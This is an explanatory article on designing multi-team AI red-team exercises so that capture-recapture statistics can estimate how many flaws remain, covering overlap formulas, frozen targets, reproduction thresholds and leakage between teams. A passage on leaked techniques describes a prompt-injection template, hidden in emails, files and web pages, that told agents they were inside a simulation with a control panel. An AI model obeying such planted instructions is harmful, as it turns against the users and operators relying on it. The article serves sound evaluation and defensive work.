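# Designing multi-team AI red-team exercises so that the overlap between findings can be interpreted

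## What the overlap between red teams can tell you

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. The term comes from military exercises and reached AI through computer security. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". When the system is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot or an AI agent, testers write prompts, hold long conversations, upload files and connect the model to tools. They record each case in which the model does something its developer meant to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon or obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Some testers are people, and others are programs that generate attacks in bulk. OpenAI's *Advancing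 red teaming with people and AI* describes the two as complementary and says that no single process captures every risk.

A *flaw* is a distinct way in which the tested model fails, as the organisers defined it in writing before the exercise. A *finding* is one team's report of one flaw, so two teams that report the same flaw produce two findings.

A red-team exercise usually ends with a list of flaws, and the developer repairs what it can. The length of the list is a poor guide to how many flaws remain, because it depends on the team's skill and hours as well as on how many flaws the model had. A list of forty flaws could come from a weak team testing a terrible model or from an excellent team testing a fairly good one.

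An empty list of findings has the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 independent test prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. That bound holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. Red-teamers also publish attack success rates, the share of attempts that succeed. These rates do not count flaws, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that they often don't support even the comparisons people use them to make between models.

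If two teams search the same model and neither knows what the other has found, the *overlap*, meaning the number of flaws that both teams found, can help you estimate the total number of flaws. A large overlap suggests that the teams have found most of what they were able to find. If they rarely find the same flaw, there are probably many more. *Capture-recapture* methods quantify this by estimating the size of a population from how often separate samples catch the same members. Biologists have used them on fish since the 1890s.

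### From overlap to an estimate

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch some days later and counts the marked fish. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the lake probably holds about five times as many fish as the biologist marked. With red teams, a finding counts as marked if it is on team A's list.

Let N be the unknown number of flaws, n₁ the number that team A found, n₂ the number that team B found, and m the overlap. The share of team B's flaws that team A also found should be close to the share of all flaws that team A found:

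m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Solving for N gives the two-sample estimate, which biologists call the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m

The hat on the N marks it as an estimate. In an invented example, which every later step of the design will also use, a model has 200 flaws. Each team has a *detection probability* of 0.2, meaning that with the effort it has, it has a one in five chance of finding any given flaw. Teams A and B each find 40 flaws. Team B finds one in five of team A's flaws, as it does of all the others, so the overlap is 8.

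| Invented example | Team B found it | Team B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Team A found it | 8 | 32 |
| Team A missed it | 32 | 128 |

The organisers can see three of these four numbers, which add up to 72 distinct flaws, but they can't see the 128 flaws that neither team found. The formula gives a total of 40 × 40 / 8 = 200, and subtracting the 72 known flaws leaves 128.

Real exercises are less tidy. Even with nothing wrong in the design, chance could have made the overlap 4 or 12 instead of 8, and the errors are lopsided because the overlap sits in the denominator. An overlap of 4 gives 400, which is 200 too many, while an overlap of 12 gives 133, which is only 67 too few. An overlap of zero gives no answer at all. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

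N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, Chapman's formula gives 41 × 41 / 9 − 1, or about 186, while the simple formula gives the true value of 200. The simple formula is exactly right only when the overlap is exactly 8, as it is here. If the organisers could rerun the exercise many times, with each team finding a random 40 of the 200 flaws, the simple formula would average about 221 and Chapman's almost exactly 200. Chapman's formula is the better default for small overlaps, though neither formula removes the variance of a single exercise, which depends mostly on how many teams and hours the budget allows.

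### Four assumptions, and which way each one breaks

*Auxiliary variables in capture-recapture modelling* (Pollock, 2002) lists the standard assumptions for animals: the population does not change between samples, every animal has the same chance of capture in each sample, and no marks are lost or overlooked. The equal-chance assumption can fail because some animals are harder to catch, or because a first capture changes the chance of a second. For red teams these two problems have different remedies, so it is easier to work with four assumptions: a fixed population, correct matching, independent samples and equal findability.

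If each team's total number of findings stays the same, a smaller overlap means a larger estimate of how many flaws the model has. An error that artificially shrinks the overlap will therefore almost always make the model look worse than it is, and inflating the overlap has the opposite effect.

A fixed population means that both teams test the same version of the model with the same settings, filters and tools. This condition usually fails because the developer repairs flaws as the reports come in. Suppose the developer repairs 20 of team A's 40 flaws before team B starts. Team B then faces 180 flaws, finds 36 of them, and shares about 4 with team A, so the estimate is 40 × 36 / 4 = 360. If an update adds 100 new flaws instead, team B finds 60, the overlap stays at 8 and the formula gives 300, which is right for team B's version but wrong for team A's. *Robustness of closed capture-recapture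 methods to violations of the closure assumption* (1999) found that in animal studies, completely random movement in and out of the study area makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. That finding doesn't apply when a developer repairs the flaws testers report, because those flaws aren't removed at random.

The estimate depends on judges correctly deciding whether two findings describe the same flaw, just as an animal count depends on marks staying on. If the judges miss 2 of the 8 true matches, the overlap falls to 6 and the estimate rises to 267. If they wrongly match two pairs of different flaws, the overlap rises to 10 and the estimate falls to 160. Software inspections have the same problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used records of software professionals at NASA who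 had searched requirements documents for defects. A single defect could surface in several places, and inspectors described it in different words, so two people had to consolidate the lists before anyone could count an overlap.

False findings also inflate the estimate of the total number of flaws, because they lengthen each team's list and seldom match anything on the other team's. If 10 of each team's 40 findings are not real flaws, but all 8 shared findings are, the estimate should be 30 × 30 / 8, or about 113. The organisers would instead report 40 × 40 / 8, or 200.

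Independent samples are harder to get. *Dependence* is any link that makes a flaw found by one team more or less likely to be found by the other. The two basic forms that Briand and colleagues name are collaboration between inspectors, which increases the number of defects they find in common, and specialisation, which reduces it. Red teams can collaborate without ever meeting, for example by starting from the same public collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) or by running the same attack software. If that doubles the overlap to 16, the estimate drops to 100. If the organisers assign team A to cyberattacks and team B to medical advice, the overlap may fall to 4 and the estimate rise to 400, although neither team has become worse at finding flaws. Statisticians measure the strength of such a link with an odds ratio when they analyse the results.

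Kaur's standard requires an independent repeat of a red-team campaign to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. Kaur also warns against counting prompts as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, has run one trial. The sample for the overlap estimate is therefore the team's whole campaign, and two halves of one team's log cannot be treated as two teams.

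The assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find fails almost everywhere. *Estimating Abundance for Closed Populations*, a set of course notes from Montana State University, describes it as the one biologists will almost always have to relax. Some flaws in a language model appear at the first rude question, and others only after a forty-turn conversation in a rare language. Both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose 40 of the 200 flaws are easy, with a detection probability of 0.6 for each team, and the other 160 are hard, with a detection probability of 0.1. Each team still finds 24 + 16 = 40 flaws on average. The expected overlap is now 14.4 easy flaws plus 1.6 hard ones, or 16, and the formula gives 100, half the true number. The organisers would know of 64 flaws and believe that 36 remained, when the actual number was 136.

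Differences in skill between the teams do not bias the estimate. If team A finds 80 of 200 equally findable flaws and team B finds 20, the expected overlap is 8, which gives the correct estimate of 200. The estimate is too low when the same flaws are easy for both teams, and too high when the flaws that are easy for one team are hard for the other, as happens with specialists.

In the extreme case, neither team can find some of the flaws. Suppose the model has 100 more flaws that appear only in Swahili, and nobody on either team speaks it. These flaws don't change any of the counts, so the estimate stays at 200 even though the true total is 300. The estimate therefore covers only flaws that the teams' methods could find, and if nothing else has gone wrong, a careful reader would treat it as a lower bound.

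Results from two teams cannot show which of these things has happened. They produce three counts (A only, B only, both), and the simple model has three unknowns: N and one detection probability per team. The model therefore always fits the counts exactly, even when its assumptions are wrong, so the fit cannot be used to check them. An overlap of 16 between two lists of 40 would be expected from 100 equally findable flaws, from 200 flaws of which 40 are easy to find, or from 200 equally findable flaws and a shared folder of prompts. More teams allow some checking, but the rest has to come from how the organisers set up the exercise.

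### Four models of who finds what

With more than two teams, statisticians have several ways to relax the assumption that every flaw is equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues define four standard models for software inspections, and the definitions also apply to red teams if we replace "inspector" with "team" and "defect" with "flaw".

| Model | Do flaws differ in findability? | Do teams differ in ability? | Chance that team i finds flaw j |
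|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No | p |
| Mt | No | Yes | pᵢ |
| Mh | Yes | No | pⱼ |
| Mth | Yes | Yes | pᵢ × pⱼ |

The letters come from ecology. The t stands for time, because catches vary from day to day, and each team corresponds to one day of trapping. The h stands for heterogeneity among the animals, which correspond to flaws. The two-sample estimate belongs to Mt, so it allows for differences between teams but not for differences in how easy the flaws are to find.

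Mth allows for differences in both teams' general ability and flaws' general findability, but it multiplies the two, so it doesn't fit a team that specializes in certain kinds of flaw. Briand and colleagues point this out for inspectors who each read a document from an assigned perspective. A cybersecurity team and a child-safety team testing the same AI model would violate this assumption in the same way.

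The usual estimator for Mh is the jackknife, which uses the number of flaws found by exactly one team, exactly two teams, and so on. In its simplest form, with k teams, it adds (k − 1)/k times the number of single-team flaws to the number of known flaws. In the invented example, two teams found 72 flaws, 64 of which appear on only one list, so the jackknife gives 72 + 64/2 = 104. With two teams, the estimate can never exceed one and a half times the number of known flaws, however many the model has, so the method needs more than two teams to be useful.

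### From design reviews to red teams

Software engineers took up the idea in the 1970s. Briand and colleagues recount that Mills proposed in 1972 to plant artificial defects in a program and see how many the testers caught, and that Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester in 1973. The closest ancestor of a multi-team red-team exercise is the design review at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, where reviewers read a software design separately before they met to discuss it. In 1992 Eick and colleagues began to use Mt to estimate the remaining faults from the overlap between these reviewers. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) describes the quota system that this method was meant to improve on, which set a minimum and maximum number of faults per page for each reviewer to find. The evidence that the estimates were accurate was weak. Eick and colleagues had no design with a known number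 of faults to check against, so they asked the reviewers, who thought the estimates seemed plausible.

Vander Wiel and Votta (1993), in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, addressed the problem that assumptions made for wildlife do not fit design reviews. They simulated reviews in which faults differed in findability and reviewers differed in ability. The standard Mt estimate could perform poorly on the whole set of faults, but it did well once they sorted the faults into a few groups of similar difficulty. In the example with 40 easy and 160 hard flaws, separate estimates give 24 × 24 / 14.4 = 40 easy flaws and 16 × 16 / 1.6 = 160 hard ones, which add up to the correct total of 200. However, every group needs at least some flaws that more than one reviewer found, and an average overlap of 1.6 hard flaws will often be 1 or 0 in practice. Somebody must also be able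 to sort flaws by difficulty without simply looking at who found them.

The method was later tested on documents with known defects. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* found that, without correction, it underestimated the faults that remained. Briand and colleagues used eight sets of inspection records with 15 to 29 known defects each, and recomputed the estimates for every possible combination of inspectors. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no model was accurate enough. They recommended the jackknife for Mh, while Vander Wiel and Votta had found that it generally did worse than the Mt estimate, even without grouping. The real inspections deserve more weight than Vander Wiel and Votta's simulation, but they were small, and neither study closely resembles a red-team exercise with 200 flaws and two teams. *Capture-recapture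 in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reviewed the literature and found that most evaluations favored the jackknife. It also found too few reports from people who had used the method in practice.

Geer, then chief information security officer at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, carried capture-recapture from software design to security. Geer wanted to know whether software vulnerabilities are sparse enough that each repair makes a real difference, or so dense that one more repair hardly matters. Geer proposed hiring three or more independent penetration testers (professionals who break into a system by agreement) to test the same target, then comparing what they find. Geer knew of nobody who had applied capture-recapture to undiscovered vulnerabilities. The column swaps the definitions of Mh and Mt. In 2026, Aggarwal and Singh returned to Geer's question in *The New Era of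 AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a blog post from the security company HackerOne, but their population estimates are based on hypothetical findings.

Searches of preprints and the wider web up to December 2026 found no published AI red-team exercise that reports a capture-recapture estimate from the overlap between teams. The closest work, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), instead draws tasks at random from the use that a system will see after release, and computes an upper bound on the chance that the next task reveals a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The bound stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies related statistics to conditions that a deployed machine-learning system has encountered too rarely.

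Both methods estimate a probability, while the overlap method estimates a count. The probability can be low even when many flaws remain. If each of the 128 unseen flaws in the invented example turned up once in ten million ordinary sessions, the chance of meeting any of them in the next session would be about one in 78,000. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker who is looking for them. For accidents in normal use, the method of Li and colleagues is more relevant and needs only one stream of tests. For deliberate misuse, the number of flaws a determined searcher could still find matters more, and the overlap can estimate that number.

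An overlap count needs many people testing the same target, and some exercises already provide that. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, describes Generative Red Team 2, an event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention. Participants all reported flaws in a single model and used the same open-source testing framework. The count also needs agreement on what one flaw is, and CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* reports from a workshop of practitioners that the field has no settled best practice and no clear answer to what makes something a model failure.

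## Fixing the target model and defining a flaw before anyone starts

Briand and colleagues could assume a fixed population of defects in software inspections because every inspector reads the same document. With a hosted language model, the developer can change the model or its filters during the exercise, and even an unchanged model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Before the teams start, the organisers therefore have to write down which system the teams will attack, which harms count, what access each team gets and what number the exercise is meant to estimate.

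### The target, the harms and the access

A *frozen target* is a model version that does not change during the exercise, along with its settings, filters and tools. The model's name is not enough to identify it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers said they need the model, its version, the access channel and the location to repair a flaw, but most of the systems collected only the model name. An overlap exercise needs all four details, plus the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), every filter on inputs and outputs, the tools the model can call, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

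Organisers can get the filters wrong without noticing. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 hackers at Generative Red Team 2, held at DEF CON, attacked OLMo, an open language model protected by a filter model called WildGuard. While judging the reports, the organisers discovered that their set-up was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal, so OLMo could still comply with the prompt. A rehearsal with a few dozen known harmful prompts, sent the same way as the teams' prompts, would probably have exposed this.

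The definition of a flaw needs the same care. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as anything that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. That suits a public reporting form, but two judges can infer different implicit policies. At DEF CON the standard was the model card, a document that describes what the developer intends the model to do and how well it does it. The judges still disagreed with participants about what counted, and they changed the rules during the event. On the first day they began paying $50 for single prompts that worked, but stopped paying it for jailbreaks at the end of that day. When a participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, the judges rewrote the model card to disclaim that use.

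These were sensible changes for an event meant to improve the documentation. In an overlap exercise, they would have made a report of legal advice count as a flaw early on but not later. The organisers should instead list the policy clauses in scope, with examples of outputs that do and do not break each one, and have the judges practise on sample outputs before the start. Even a plausible list of harmful prompts can differ greatly from the policy behind it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published jailbreak study. Complying with one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

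The organisers record whether each team gets a chat window or a programming interface, whether it can set the temperature or read the system prompt, and how many requests it may send. They also need to know whether the developer's abuse detection can suspend a team's accounts. Losing a random week to a suspension only lowers a team's detection probability, but suspensions triggered only by biology prompts prevent the team from finding biology-related flaws.

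### What a change halfway does to the overlap

Suppose in the invented example team A works for two weeks and team B for the next two. In between, the developer tightens a filter, which blocks 80 of the 200 flaws, including the same share of those team A found as of those it missed. Team B now faces 120 flaws and finds 24. Only 24 of team A's 40 flaws still work, and team B finds 4.8 of them on average. The overlap has fallen from 8 in proportion to team B's total, so 40 × 24 / 4.8 still gives 200.

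That estimate is correct for the earlier version of the model, but the current version has 120 flaws. When a population only loses members between the two occasions, as here, the estimate describes the population on the first occasion. Briand and colleagues say that it describes the population on the second occasion when animals enter or leave, which is correct for arrivals but not for departures alone.

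Real filter updates rarely affect flaws so evenly, because developers aim them at well-known jailbreaks, which both teams would have found. In the version of the example with 40 easy flaws and 160 hard ones, each team finds each easy flaw with probability 0.6 and each hard one with probability 0.1. If the update blocks all the easy flaws, team B finds only 16 flaws, and its overlap with team A falls from 16 to 1.6. The estimate becomes 40 × 16 / 1.6 = 400, although the model had 200 flaws before the update and has 160 after it.

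Running both teams over the same dates limits the error the update causes. If both teams work at a steady pace and the evenly spread update arrives halfway, it affects both lists, and the estimate is about 185.

Providers can also change a model without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-week exercise using one endpoint would have about a 6% chance of being affected. The rate ranged from zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints to 2.2 per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks. All but three of the suspected changes affected models whose weights anyone can download, so organisers testing such a model can avoid the problem by running it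 themselves.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a 2025 case in which infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

The best protection is a separate, pinned copy of the whole system that the developer hosts only for the exercise. The developer can repair a dangerous flaw in the public product on the day a team reports it, while the teams continue testing the pinned copy. This requires computing power and some engineering time, and the tested version will be slightly out of date by the end.

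Organisers should still check the copy every day with a *canary set*, a fixed group of probes whose usual results they know. A cheap way to start is the 2025 method from Chauvin and colleagues, which sends the single letter "x", asks for one token (a word or piece of a word) in return, and compares the probabilities of the most likely tokens with those from earlier runs. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices and can detect a single step of further training. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. The 2026 method works without them by finding prompts for which two tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the model alters its answer.

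Neither kind of probe is likely to set off a safety filter, so a new filter could leave the results of both unchanged. The canary set therefore also needs harmful requests that the model answers about half the time. Twenty of these, each sent ten times a day, should produce about 100 harmful answers a day, with a standard deviation of 7. An alarm that sounds when the daily count is below 79 or above 121 would go off by chance about once a year. If a new filter cut the rate of harmful answers from 50% to 35%, the alarm would sound on the first day about nine times in ten.

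The organisers also have to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, because once results exist, people will favour the rule that suits them. One workable rule is to pause both teams, repeat the canary run, and restore the old version if the repeat confirms the change. If the developer can't restore it, the organisers either start again or discard every flaw found after the change. Discarding findings can leave little data to interpret. If the change came halfway through the invented exercise, each team would have about 21 flaws, with an overlap of about 2.

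### How often a failure has to repeat

Even a frozen model can give different answers to the same prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, at various temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one verdict, such as a refusal on one try and compliance on another.

At temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token, results still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in hardware arithmetic and to inconsistency in the AI judge. Unclear rules seem to add to the instability, which affected 89% of copyright requests but none of the 15 about self-harm. The models were small, and larger ones may be steadier, but a single harmful answer is weak evidence of a flaw in any model that samples its words at random.

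The organisers therefore need a *reproduction threshold*, which states how many times they will rerun a reported failure and how many of those reruns must fail. If a failure truly occurs on a share p of tries, and the reruns are independent, the chance that at least k of 10 reruns show it is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(10, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 10

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j reruns out of 10.

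| True failure rate | Passes "1 of 10" | Passes "3 of 10" | Passes "5 of 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% | almost never |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% | 15% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 94.5% | 62% |

The right threshold depends on the harm. An attacker who can automate a request will try it a hundred times, so a 1% failure rate matters for weapons instructions in a way that it doesn't for rude language. The threshold also determines the population of flaws that the organisers are counting. If the invented model also had 300 behaviours that each failed on 10% of tries, about 21 of them would count as flaws under a "3 of 10" rule, and about 195 under a "1 of 10" rule.

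OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (2026), which pays outsiders for reports, requires attacks that use text to hijack a user's AI agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The announcement gives no number of reruns. If the rule were at least 5 reproductions in 10 reruns, a failure that occurs exactly half the time would be rejected 38% of the time. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had experts score reproducibility from 1 to 10, which helps to rank vulnerabilities but doesn't give a cut-off for counting them.

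The organisers should do the reruns themselves, in fresh sessions on the frozen target. If a prompt works 1% of the time, a team that sends it a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success, so the success that led to the report must not count towards the ten. For a long conversation, a fixed transcript may stop making sense as soon as the model replies differently, so the team has to submit instructions that another person can follow.

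Each flaw should also get a single verdict that applies to both teams. Suppose each of the 200 flaws in the invented example appears on 30% of tries. One "3 of 10" test would pass about 123 of them, and if the organisers apply each result to both lists, the estimate is also about 123. If they test each team's finding separately, a shared flaw often passes for one team and fails for the other, so the overlap drops from about 5 to about 3 and the estimate rises to 200. If they test a shared flaw twice and accept it when either test passes, the estimate falls to about 103. A simple solution is for the judges to decide first which findings match, and for the organisers then to test only one of the two submitted prompts, picked at random.

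### When two teams' numbers belong together

*Comparison requires valid measurement* uses clinical trials to explain when red-team numbers are comparable. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate doesn't show which drug is better. The paper finds the same mistake in a jailbreak study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model. The researchers generated one answer per harmful request for the rival, but 392 for their own method, and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

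The paper derives from this two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and the one-try and 392-try rates fail this condition. *Measurement validity* requires that the numbers measure those quantities accurately. In one of the paper's examples, two models each truly fail on half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly missed failures on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

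The paper exempts red-teaming that only collects examples, but its argument applies to an overlap estimate, which turns those examples into a measurement. In an invented example, team A reports any failure it has seen once, while team B reports only failures that occur on at least half of tries. The model has 200 flaws that meet team B's criterion and 300 more that appear on about one try in 20. Team A finds 40 of the common flaws and 30 of the rare ones, team B finds 40 common ones, and 8 flaws are on both lists. The formula gives 70 × 40 / 8 = 350, which matches neither the 200 flaws by team B's criterion nor the 500 by team A's. Central reruns with a "3 of 10" rule would remove nearly all of team A's 30 rare flaws and bring the estimate close to 200.

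Prizes can accidentally lead teams to use different criteria for what counts as a flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of the program's biology and chemistry safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. A team that wants the larger prize has little reason to report a prompt that gets only one question answered, although another team might report ten such prompts.

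### What the count refers to

Kaur points out that an observed harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and with what aims and resources) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate while the model stays the same. A count of flaws depends on the same things, so the organisers should write the quantity they want to estimate as a full sentence before the start. For the invented example it could read:

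> The exercise estimates how many distinct flaws, under the attached definition, this model version has with the listed settings, filters and tools. A flaw counts if it causes a failure in at least 3 of 10 central reruns and teams of this kind could reach it through the chat window and the programming interface.

The sentence leaves out the teams' hours because, in theory, more hours make each flaw more likely to be found without changing the number of flaws. In practice, a flaw that each team has a one in a thousand chance of finding will hardly affect the overlap, and the estimate will mostly miss it.

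The sentence reporting the estimate should state the kind of team and its access, because someone with a copy of the model's weights can use its internal calculations to construct attacks that a chat user would be very unlikely to find. The estimate of 128 unseen flaws in the example doesn't include the flaws those attacks would expose. If the developer changes the system prompt after the exercise, the organisers can retest the 72 known flaws on the new version, but the estimate of 128 still applies to the old one.

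## Keeping teams from learning each other's results

Each team must find its flaws independently for the overlap to measure how thoroughly the teams have searched. If team B reports a flaw because someone on team A mentioned it over lunch, the overlap grows by one, but the increase is not evidence of how well team B finds flaws.

### How a leak lowers the estimate

In the invented example, two teams each find 40 of 200 flaws, with an overlap of 8. Suppose that in the last week team B hears about 10 of team A's findings that it had missed, and reports them too. Team B now has 50 findings and the overlap is 18, so the estimated total falls from 200 to 40 × 50 / 18, or about 111. The teams still know of 72 distinct flaws between them, so the organisers now believe that 39 remain, when the true number is 128.

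If ℓ findings leak from team A to team B, and team B had none of them already, the estimate becomes

N̂ = n₁ × (n₂ + ℓ) / (m + ℓ)

| Leaked findings | Team B's total | Overlap | Estimated flaws | Estimated flaws still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 8 | 200 | 128 |
| 1 | 41 | 9 | 182 | 110 |
| 3 | 43 | 11 | 156 | 84 |
| 10 | 50 | 18 | 111 | 39 |
| 32 | 72 | 40 | 72 | 0 |

The first leaked finding does the most damage. If team B learns everything team A knows, the formula implies that no flaws remain.

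An error of this size can change what the developer does next. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated software inspections and checked whether the estimates led to the right decision about reinspecting a document. One of their rules passes a document if the inspectors have found at least 57% of the estimated defects, which is about the average for real inspections. The model in the example should fail by that rule, because the teams have found 72 of 200 flaws (36%). After the leak, they appear to have found 72 of 111 (65%), so the model passes.

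A leaked technique can be worse than a leaked finding. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people hid malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that AI agents read. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

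Suppose 20 of the 200 flaws in the invented example can be exploited with a template like this. Team A invents the template and finds all 20, along with 20 of the other 180 flaws. Without the template, team B finds a fifth of the 20 and a fifth of the 180, and the estimate is 200 as before. If team B hears about the template, it finds all 20 of those flaws plus 36 others. The overlap rises from 8 to 24 and the estimate falls to 40 × 56 / 24, or about 93, even though team B has not copied any reports.

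### Referrals between case lists

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many people have a condition from the overlap between official lists, because the organisations that keep the lists often refer people to each other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call a referred person "precaptured". That person's second appearance gives no information about population size. They compare such referrals to setting aside some of the fish from one net and counting them in the second sample.

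If a person on the first list would have appeared on the second anyway with probability p, and the first organisation refers a share q of its cases to the second, the probability that someone on the first list is also on the second becomes p + q(1 − p). If a random quarter of team A's findings leaks to team B, team B's chance of reporting each of team A's findings rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4. The overlap doubles to 16, and the estimate is 40 × 48 / 16 = 120. This is slightly closer to the true total than 111 because team B would have found two of the ten leaked flaws by itself.

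With more than two lists, a statistical model can be used to correct for the referrals, but the estimate can depend heavily on which model is chosen. Jones and colleagues tried this with 192,551 people in England who appeared on lists of drug users in treatment, arrested for possession or on probation. Four models of the links between the lists fitted the counts perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. Standard practice would have selected the model with the highest total, a figure experts considered infeasible.

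The researchers then simulated two populations of 200,000 with different patterns of referral. The standard choice of model gave estimates of about 174,000 for one and 307,000 for the other, so leaks among three or more teams can bias an estimate in either direction. A model that matched the second pattern of referrals gave 199,800, but Jones and colleagues could write it only because they had created the data. Their main advice is to choose sources without complicated links. Organisers of a red-team exercise can follow this advice more easily than epidemiologists, who usually have to work with existing lists.

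### How results travel

Shared chat channels are the most obvious way for teams to learn each other's results. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, forbids participants to discuss or share jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes. It also runs a chat server for participants and a live leaderboard. The ban may be enough for a fair contest, but teams should have no common channel if their results will be used to estimate overlap, because a team can learn where to look even from a question like "has anyone got the medical one to work?"

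Leaderboards reveal less detail, but they reveal it to every team at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with almost 2,000 participants and several leaderboards, which rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a target. Even if a leaderboard shows no prompts, teams can learn from changes in the scores. If a rival's score jumps an hour after a new scenario opens, the others can guess that the scenario has a quick solution.

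Organisers leak results too, usually while trying to help. At the DEF CON event, McGregor and colleagues gave participants generous one-to-one feedback, partly because there had been no time to train them beforehand. A judge who has just read team A's report will find it hard to advise team B without steering it towards or away from the same flaw. McGregor and colleagues also suggest that future events publish a leaderboard of successful reports as examples for others. That would make the overlap useless for estimation, though it is sensible for a bug bounty, where the aim is better reports and fewer duplicates.

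Some people work for two teams, particularly freelancers and staff of companies with a common owner. Trend Micro's rules for the October 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest limit each company to one registration. Organizers of an overlap exercise need to go further and ask each tester individually about other engagements. AI agents that keep notes between jobs can also carry results from one team to the other if both use the same installation.

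Public posts are easier to prohibit. Gray Swan keeps all submissions to one of its events private until 30 days after the event ends, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications with a non-disclosure agreement.

The developer can also reveal a finding by reacting to it. When the DEF CON judges changed the model card to rule out legal advice, anyone who reread it could work out what another participant had just reported. Freezing the target model prevents changes to the model from revealing findings, but changes to its documentation or to the developer's public product can still reveal them.

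### Paying for duplicates

An exercise can also make the overlap too small. Under many bounty rules, only the first report of a flaw earns money, so a team has a reason to skip flaws it expects the others to find. If team B leaves out half of the 8 shared flaws, it has 36 findings and an overlap of 4, and the estimate rises to 360. If it also uses the saved time to find 4 flaws that team A missed, the estimate is 400. If team B reports none of the shared flaws and doesn't replace them, the simple formula divides by zero, and Chapman's correction gives 41 × 33 / 1 − 1, or 1,352.

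Pwn2Own shows how far contest rules can go in this direction. Trend Micro draws the order of the contestants at random, and the first to break into a target normally ends the contest for that target, so there is no second set of findings to compare. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, like the one for GPT-5, reserved its top reward for the first prompt that got every safety question answered, and OpenAI (2026) later doubled that reward to $50,000. The company could also give smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion. These programmes are meant to find serious flaws quickly, and a second report of the same flaw does little to help with that.

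Telling teams to avoid known flaws has a similar effect if each team has to guess what the others know. Giving all teams the same written list of excluded flaws before the exercise starts is fine, because those flaws are then outside the population that the exercise estimates.

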